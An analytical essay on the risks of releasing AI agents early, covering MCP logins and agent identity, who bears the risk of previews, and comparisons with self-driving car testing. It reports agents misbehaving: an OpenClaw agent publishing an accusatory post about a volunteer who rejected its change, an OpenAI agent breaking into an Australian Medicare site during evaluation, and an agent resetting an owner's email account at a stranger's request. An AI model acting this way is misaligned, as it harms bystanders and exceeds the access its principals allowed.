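Hosting companies may be able to make logins standard where the specification has not. Sohail reached 56 servers on Smithery, a commercial platform that handles authentication for its customers, and 53 of them required a login. Only 10 of 20 servers elsewhere did. The sample is small and dates from June 2025, and careful developers may have preferred Smithery. But a platform's default protects every customer who doesn't change it. One drawback is that a login also stops outsiders from scanning a server's tools for hidden instructions.

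### The July 2026 redesign

The maintainers also replaced a basic part of MCP. Until July 2026, a client opened a session that the server had to remember for every later request. An operator with many machines therefore had to send each client back to the same machine or give all the machines a shared memory. In the new version, each request carries everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it.

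This was a breaking change, 20 months after launch, to a protocol with hundreds of millions of monthly downloads. It seems to have gone fairly smoothly. The maintainers published a release candidate in May and allowed ten weeks for testing (Model Context Protocol, 2026). GitHub (2026) adopted the new version before its official release, using a wrapper that kept older clients working. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub could then remove a database it had consulted on every request, and most server developers didn't need to change anything to stay connected. Developers whose software relied on session identifiers had to do more work.

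The redesign shows that MCP could still change after it was widely adopted. But it was one of the changes developers had most wanted, because it made servers cheaper and easier to run. Adding a login, by contrast, takes the server's operator time, while much of the benefit goes to the people whose data it protects.

Some known weaknesses remain for the sake of compatibility. Under a policy adopted with the redesign, a deprecated feature must keep working for at least twelve months. The maintainers now plan releases for March and September, so the first regular release that could drop automatic registration is September 2027, two and a half years after they recommended it. The same policy covers sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. *Breaking the Protocol* criticised sampling as a route for injection in January 2026, and the maintainers deprecated it in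 July without citing that criticism.

Breaking changes are also likely to become rarer. The maintainers said they didn't intend such changes to be the norm, and expected developers to be able to adopt future versions without rewriting the same code. That is good for developers, but it will make any mistake in the July design harder to remove than the sessions were.

### Agents that look like people

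Computer-use agents depend on an older interface, the web page designed for people. When an agent works in a browser where the user has logged in, it acts through the user's account, and the site's operator may not be able to tell whether the user or the agent is clicking. A shop that doesn't know an agent is placing the order can't easily apply a lower spending limit or ask for an extra confirmation.

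Early release let agents work through this existing interface without any cooperation from the sites they visited. The identity systems behind most logins make the problem worse because they don't account for an agent acting for a person. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these systems assume a single party, either a person or a machine with predictable behaviour.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has inherited the same assumption. Its November 2026 roadmap says that authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", although the caller may be an agent working while the user is away. In practice, servers often rely on manually pasted keys and long-lived credentials, which anyone who steals them can use as the agent would.

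One remedy on the roadmap would require an agent to prove that it holds a secret key each time it uses a credential, so that a stolen credential would be useless without the key. Others would give agents their own identities or let an agent pass narrower permissions to its helpers. The maintainers are also discussing a way for software to attest that a person is present. The Forum suggests new standards that would let ordinary websites declare which content is meant for AI.

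Most of this was still at an early stage. The MCP working group on agent identity was only forming in November 2026, and the maintainers had postponed the next release from December to March 2027.

Adoption will also face the problem Arthur described. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop each day and 100 identify themselves. The shop can set rules for those 100, but it can't assume that everyone else is a person. If it blocks agents that identify themselves, it rewards the ones that don't. Identification becomes much more useful once nearly all agents identify themselves, so the first companies to adopt it get little in return for their effort.

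### The withdrawal of Atlas

OpenAI's Atlas browser is the clearest case of a company giving up an early interface. In August 2026, ten months after Atlas launched, Huxiu reported that Sam Altman had said OpenAI dropped Atlas and its video product Sora to concentrate its computing power and staff elsewhere. He reportedly described the two products as good but not the most important.

The report is correct about the browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. Users had to export their bookmarks themselves, and their open tabs and history might not transfer, but this was a modest inconvenience for a product less than a year old.

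But OpenAI withdrew only the browser. It moved the agent into ChatGPT and Codex, where it promised better navigation, support for account logins, and file downloads, which the agent in Atlas could not do at launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the closure as more of a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing. The closure therefore shows that a company can abandon an interface it alone controls, but it does not show that a company can take autonomy back from users.

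### Which choices lasted

MCP itself now looks fixed, because a rival would need a very large advantage to displace it. Its session design did not become fixed, but replacing it required some developers to migrate. The login rules are much better than they were in 2024, but every revision has still allowed servers to run without a login. The practice of letting agents act as their users on websites built for people is the hardest to change, because millions of sites would have to take part.

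This supports premise 5 only in part. Waiting would not have removed the mixing of data and instructions, and some of the repairs came from experience. For example, the maintainers released a feature for long-running tasks as an experiment in November 2025 and redesigned it after production use exposed problems. But if the protocol had required a login from the start, it would not have had to accommodate thousands of open servers. Anthropic could have foreseen the need for logins without releasing anything, because web services had required them for decades.

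## Who bears the risk of a public preview

An agent working through its user's account can affect the owner of a website, the recipient of an email or a stranger whose records sit on a server. None of these people agreed to take part in a preview. If the mistakes of weak agents are the price of learning, the four groups involved pay it on very different terms:

| Group | What it agreed to | What it can gain | What it can lose |
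|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Terms it wrote itself | Revenue and feedback | Reputation, and damages it has tried to limit by contract |
| User | The developer's terms | Time and convenience | Money, files and accounts |
| Business that deploys the agent | A commercial contract | Lower costs | Data and customers, plus claims from people its agent harms |
| Third party | Nothing | Usually nothing directly | Any of the above, without warning |

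### Precautions left to users

When Anthropic launched computer use, it told beta users to take "the relevant precautions" against prompt injection and pointed developers to further guidance. OpenAI expected Operator's users to approve significant actions and to stay on the page while the agent worked on sensitive sites. Relying on users makes some sense because only they know what they meant the agent to do, but most people supervise agents poorly. In Anthropic's later study of permission prompts, paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Precautions that depend on users also protect strangers only to the extent that users consider how the agent might affect them.

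The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and divides it among developers, deployers, toolmakers, users and third parties. The third parties are merchants and host sites, which may be able to detect what an agent is authorized to do. This division gives work to businesses that never asked for agents, and they can't do that work if they can't tell an agent from an ordinary customer.

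Even a small accident can leave responsibility unclear. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent she did not own to delete an email containing her secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the email account. She approved this twice, and the agent's owner lost his setup. The researcher had approved the reset, the owner had not given the agent the right tool, and the model's developer had trained a model that took such orders from a stranger. Shapira and colleagues leave open who should be held responsible for such harm.

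### What the terms of service settle

In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual customers outside Europe offered the service "as is", without a warranty that it would work properly. They capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240 if an agent sent $5,000 to the wrong account, unless local consumer law overrode the cap. Anthropic's consumer terms that year had a similar cap and made users responsible for the actions Claude took for them.

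Businesses took on more risk because OpenAI's terms required them to indemnify the company, covering its costs if someone else sued over their use of the service. If a delivery firm's agent harmed a stranger and the stranger sued OpenAI, the firm could have to pay for OpenAI's losses as well as its own.

These terms can't take away a third party's right to sue, since the third party never accepted them. In that narrow sense, third parties are better protected than users, but in practice they have to find out that an agent caused the harm and who was running it, then prove that somebody was legally at fault.

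### The comparison with research on people

Universities and hospitals that experiment on people usually have to get participants' informed consent and let them withdraw at any time. An independent board reviews the plan first and can refuse it, and riskier trials have monitors who can recommend stopping them. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American rules on such research, also addresses whether the people who bear the burdens of research are the ones who will benefit.

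A public preview resembles research in that developers use it to learn about risks, which Anthropic and OpenAI both gave as a reason for releasing agents they knew to be unreliable. Users could stop whenever they liked, and the "beta" or "research preview" label gave them some warning. OpenAI had outsiders test Operator before launch, but they could not block the release, and the company did its own monitoring afterwards.

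The comparison fails in other ways. People use an agent to get something done, such as ordering groceries, whereas a volunteer in an early drug trial may expect no benefit. Companies also learn from nearly everything they sell. If learning from customers were enough to require an ethics board, a supermarket would need one to test a new shelf layout. American law doesn't require ethics review for companies that pay for their own product research. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 people to see whether emotions spread between users. The journal that published the results later expressed concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal research rules.

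Defenders of early release can fairly reject full ethical review of every preview. Their position is weaker when the main justification for exposing people to an unready product is learning. If the knowledge is valuable enough to excuse the errors, it is reasonable to ask developers for some of the protections that researchers provide, such as an independent monitor who can stop the trial.

Those protections would still not cover the people who most need them, because research rules mainly protect participants. Even if every user of an agent consented fully, the person who receives the misdirected medical record would not have consented.

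### A volunteer and an agent with no known owner

In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human behind each contribution. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. It had searched his earlier work for material, and accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

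Shambaugh had not used the agent or accepted anyone's terms, and at first he could not tell who was running it, though that person later came forward anonymously. The agent posted an apology within about a day, but its accusations were already public, and Shambaugh, a volunteer, had to defend his reputation over a routine decision. Little money was at stake, which is typical when bystanders are harmed and is one reason such cases seldom reach court. OpenClaw has no company behind it in the way that Operator had OpenAI, so the harm came from releasing agent software openly. A company's preview would at least have given Shambaugh somebody to complain to.

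### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government later gave to parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

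The agent was an internal one, not a public product, and Information Age reports that it lacked the safeguards usual in public models. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the breach occurred during exercises to rate models' performance. OpenAI confirmed in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it happened during "internal training and evaluation".

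OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. According to the email, the agent had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

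Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email. When the news became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" (Compton 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

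The breach came from a test, not a public release, so it can't count as a harm of releasing early. If anything, it weakens the case for learning from closed trials instead, because a closed trial keeps the risk inside the company only if the agent can't reach anyone outside. Customers of a preview at least know they are using one, whereas Services Australia didn't know a test was under way, and its staff spent days investigating a problem that OpenAI had known about for a month.

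### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the other major case, the third party was Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, and it objected to an agent that was working as intended. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon sued because the Assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts at the customers' request. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms.

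Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's. The court issued an injunction to keep the Assistant out while the case continued, but stays kept it from taking effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

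On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, those servers never connected to Amazon's. The hacking law punishes whoever gains access without permission, and the judges held that the user was the one gaining access because the Assistant was "a tool, not a person".

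The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as legally and technically right. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. But *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as saying they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts, the civil wrongs for which people can sue. They added that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

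Protecting the developer may therefore shift legal risk to the user. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asked in a comment on McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. A customer who accepted Amazon's terms years ago may be breaking that contract without realising it by switching on the Assistant.

The decision also gives developers a reason to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' sites, as WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises. Operator made such connections because its browser ran on OpenAI's machines. This setup was safer for users because it kept the agent away from their own files, but it could expose the developer to more legal risk.

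In its latest ruling, on 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint 11 days later. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August decision rested on the court's understanding of how Comet works.

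Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, though Meta had said that the agent couldn't see passwords. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because it objects to agents bypassing its personalised shopping pages, which customers may be glad to avoid. But Amazon can afford engineers to detect agents and lawyers to fight them, while a small shop facing the same traffic has neither.

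### What developers disclose

Consent means little if people can't find out what they are consenting to. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which university researchers published in February 2026, looked for safety information on 30 leading agents. It found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it.

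These figures measure what developers disclose, not how carefully they test, since a developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing. Products from OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four, and both companies had published the failure rates of their first agents. The argument for early release looks better for developers like these than for the rest of the industry, where customers and outsiders often have no published results to check.

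### Altman's "bad things"

Sam Altman told Politico in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and for "people having the agency". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman would not trade those gains for a promise of no misuse, though he made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control.

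Societies do accept some harm from useful things, and a rule against any harm would forbid nearly every new technology. But Altman's exception depends on how bad the harm is, while the usual objection is about who suffers it. Suppose an agent is worth $10 to each of a million users and costs 1,000 strangers $5,000 each. The users gain $10 million and the strangers lose $5 million, so there is a net gain, but the strangers are still worse off. Charging each user $5 would compensate the strangers in full and leave every user better off. Without some such compensation, Altman is asking one group to accept bad things so that another can have the benefits. His appeal to agency has the same weakness, because the strangers did not choose to take the risk.

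### Liability, reporting and insurance

Liability law could supply such an arrangement. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and nobody is sure what reasonable care is for a new kind of product. Laws that depend on what a person knew or intended are even harder to apply. The law firm Shumaker points out that a court may have to decide whose knowledge and intentions count when an agent acts.

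Strict liability would make the developer pay for certain harms however careful it had been. Suppose a better monitor costs $3 million and would prevent $5 million of losses to strangers. Installing it would save a strictly liable developer $2 million, but a developer that never pays for those losses would save money by leaving it out. Strict liability would also give the developer a reason to keep a preview small until the agent improved.

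The European Union has moved partway in this direction. A directive adopted in 2024 gives member states until 9 December 2026 to apply strict liability for defective products to software. It covers only individuals, for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, and it exempts open-source software supplied outside a business. It would therefore not have helped Services Australia, Amazon or Shambaugh.

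A duty to report incidents would reduce the delay between a company discovering a breach and disclosing it. European law gives organisations 72 hours to notify regulators after learning of a serious breach of personal data. A similar deadline for break-ins by agents would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and it might discourage companies from looking for breaches. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require companies to search their logs.

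Insurance could pay victims when the attacker or the agent's owner has no money, which is why most countries require drivers to insure against harm to other road users. In the earlier hypothetical example of a mass-market agent with access to payments, expected losses were $10 million a month over 100 million tasks, so insurance would cost about ten cents a task, plus the insurer's costs and profit. If premiums rose with the error rate, owners would also pay less to insure safer agents. But one successful prompt injection could hijack thousands of agents on the same day, and insurers dislike having to pay many claims at once. They would also need figures on losses per task, which companies don't publish. And victims can't claim on a policy without knowing whose agent did the damage, so compulsory insurance would work only if each agent carried an identifier, like a car's number plate.

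## Public testing of driver assistance and self-driving cars as a precedent

The public testing of automated driving is the closest precedent for releasing AI agents early. For more than a decade, companies have been improving their systems on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part. Tesla sold unfinished systems, while Waymo had trained drivers supervise its cars for years before running them without drivers.

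### Why test driving can't prove that a car is safe

American roads had only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

Let *F* be the chance of a death on any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, *n* has to be so large that a car with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

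(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

With *F* at 1.09 in 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, in which 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate.

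Common harms are much easier to measure than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car's injury rate is no higher. Test driving can therefore show whether a car often injures people, but deaths are too rare to measure this way. Agents pose the same problem, since a preview reveals common errors long before it reveals rare disasters.

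Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment "will be the true test". But if those unproven cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people in those six weeks.

The calculation also assumes that nobody knows anything about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, one researcher objected that no company would build a car without taking precautions that gave it some confidence beforehand. The researcher preferred to ask how much test driving adds to that confidence. This is a better question, and answering it may take fewer miles. Software updates, however, may increase the miles needed. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that advises the American government, warned that earlier miles may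 no longer be good evidence once a company changes the software. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a long clean record usually belongs to an older model.

### RAND's argument against waiting

If testing can't settle the matter, somebody has to decide how good is good enough. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Both worked at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, whose article *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the choice with two scenarios:

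| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars about 90% safer than people | 2035 | From the start |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves more lives in this scenario because the cars improve by being driven. They become nearly perfect in 2035, five years before the stricter policy allows the first sale. Kalra and Groves modeled 500 such scenarios. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of them, and early release also saved more lives in the short run in nearly all of them.

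The result depends on the figures users enter for how fast cars will improve and how quickly people will buy them. Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model calculates deaths from those figures but doesn't predict the figures themselves. Waiting did about as well as early release when cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Waymo later came fairly close to doing this, with a fleet of well under 2,000 cars.

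Kalra and Groves also worried about a public backlash. In *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves told Transport Topics that early deaths might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, though RAND states that this did not influence the work.

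RAND's argument doesn't support releasing agents while they are weak, though defenders of early release can use its point about learning from public use. Even the early cars in RAND's model drive better than the people they replace, so every year of delay leads to more deaths. Operator was far worse than people at ordinary computer tasks. By RAND's standard, the time to release a computer-use agent would have been around March 2026, when GPT-5.4 outscored the students tested on OSWorld, and only if it also did less harm than a person doing the same work.

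### Tesla and the inattentive customer

Tesla released Autopilot in 2015 and labelled its steering feature "beta". Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers Full Self-Driving Beta, which also handles city streets. For a time the company admitted drivers based on a safe-driving score. In November 2022 it dropped that condition and opened the system to every North American customer who had paid for it.

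The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the car hit something in its path in 211 of them, and those crashes killed 14 people. In 109 cases, investigators could determine when the hazard became visible, and in 59 of these an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Where investigators could measure braking, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

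These drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for showing they were paying attention. NHTSA blamed the combination of weak driver monitoring and a system that drivers could use almost anywhere, and thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. It described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

A review of crashes leaves out the times an alert driver prevented one, so it can't show how often supervision works. It also doesn't show that drivers paid less attention as Autopilot improved. Better evidence for that comes from Google, which lent some employees a driver assistance system for highways in 2013 and filmed them using it. John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, said that some napped or put on make-up at high speed because the system worked well enough for them to trust it. Tesla's customers later showed the same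 problem on public roads, but Google had already found it in a small trial with its own staff, and it stopped developing driver assistance to concentrate on cars that would need no driver.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to add stronger warnings and controls. It did this through a software update and left Autopilot on, whereas Marcus wants agents withdrawn from sale. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 98.8% of the cars as repaired, but it is less clear whether the repair worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 after 20 further crashes, noting in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

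Tesla also learned less from its customers than the size of its fleet suggests. Its cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. In November 2023, a car using Full Self-Driving in poor visibility was involved in a fatal crash. In June 2024, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to help the system detect such conditions. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine similar crashes that NHTSA had identified. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of these crashes in March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), and KSL reported that it now covered 3.2 million cars (*US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*).

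### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash harmed two people who had not bought a Tesla or accepted its warnings. Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

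A Miami jury decided in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (凤凰网, 2026). Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla's instructions to supervise the car therefore shifted most, but not all, of the blame to the driver. An appeals court could still change this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the verdict, and three state attorneys general argued that such large punitive damages would discourage useful innovation.

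Tesla has since avoided similar trials by settling. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports a settlement over a fatal 2023 crash, and Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026) reports another over a crash into a parked fire truck. Settlements can compensate families, but they leave other companies unsure what the law requires.

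Tesla began carrying passengers in September 2026 in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or brake pedal. The next day, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car met federal safety rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's taxis of speeding in school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the evidence was three videos and four incidents, with no crashes, and that the regulator has 120 days from receiving a petition to decide. An outsider with a video can get a formal answer from a regulator about a car, but nobody can yet do this for an AI agent.

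### Waymo's slower route

Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009 with trained drivers ready to take over. By the end of 2015, the cars had covered about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes. The project, which became Waymo, did not open fully driverless rides to the public until October 2020, and only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo mapped each area in detail before carrying passengers there. California also required separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial service.

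In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though the second figure is based on few crashes. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the study can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Waymo has an interest in the result, but companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the count.

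Waymo was cautious, but it still had to learn from public use. In December 2025, it recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

Waymo's approach produced much better evidence about its own safety than Tesla's did, and it didn't rely on customers to stay alert. But it may not have saved more lives. Waymo serves a few cities with expensive cars, whereas millions of people own a Tesla, and driver assistance may have prevented crashes that nobody recorded. NHTSA considers Autopilot's crash rate uncertain because of gaps in Tesla's data.

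### Uber and Cruise

Trained supervisors can fail too. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, and Uber's operator in the driver's seat had been watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its operators badly. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

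Uber stopped testing everywhere, resumed on a small scale nine months later, and sold the business in 2020.

In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide and later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

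One accident stopped Uber's programme and another stopped Cruise's, while Autopilot stayed on sale after 14 deaths in one category of crash alone. This is probably partly because few people relied on Uber's or Cruise's cars, but about two million owners already had Autopilot. California could also suspend Cruise by withdrawing a permit, whereas NHTSA had to investigate Autopilot for more than two years before Tesla agreed to a recall. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla's drivers were legally in charge and its cars covered far more miles. But it fits the critics' claim that a product is easiest to stop before many people own it.

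### How far the comparison extends to agents

The failure of human supervision is the part of the car precedent that applies most directly to AI agents. Drivers using Autopilot behaved much like the Claude Code users who approved nearly every permission prompt, and even a paid operator stopped watching a car that usually drove well.

Other lessons depend on institutions that don't exist for agents. Regulators know how often human drivers kill people, so they have a standard for judging a self-driving car. Nobody knows how often office workers send emails to the wrong person, so there is no such standard for an agent that sends email. Companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA since 2021, while figures for agents come mostly from voluntary disclosures and surveys.

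Software faults affect a whole fleet of cars, but each crash happens in one place and people usually notice it. An AI agent can run as thousands of copies, reach organisations in many countries on the same day, and cause harm that leaves no visible damage. Developers can update both cars and agents quickly, which makes faults easier to fix but also lets new ones spread just as fast.

Road conditions also mostly don't change in response to the cars. Glare doesn't get worse when Tesla improves its cameras, so miles driven last year are reasonable evidence about driving on similar roads this year. An agent's past record is weaker evidence about future attacks, because attackers adapt to its defences.

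In RAND's model, a more capable car is just a safer one, because it crashes less often and still does nothing but drive. A more capable agent also makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but it can do things earlier agents couldn't, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
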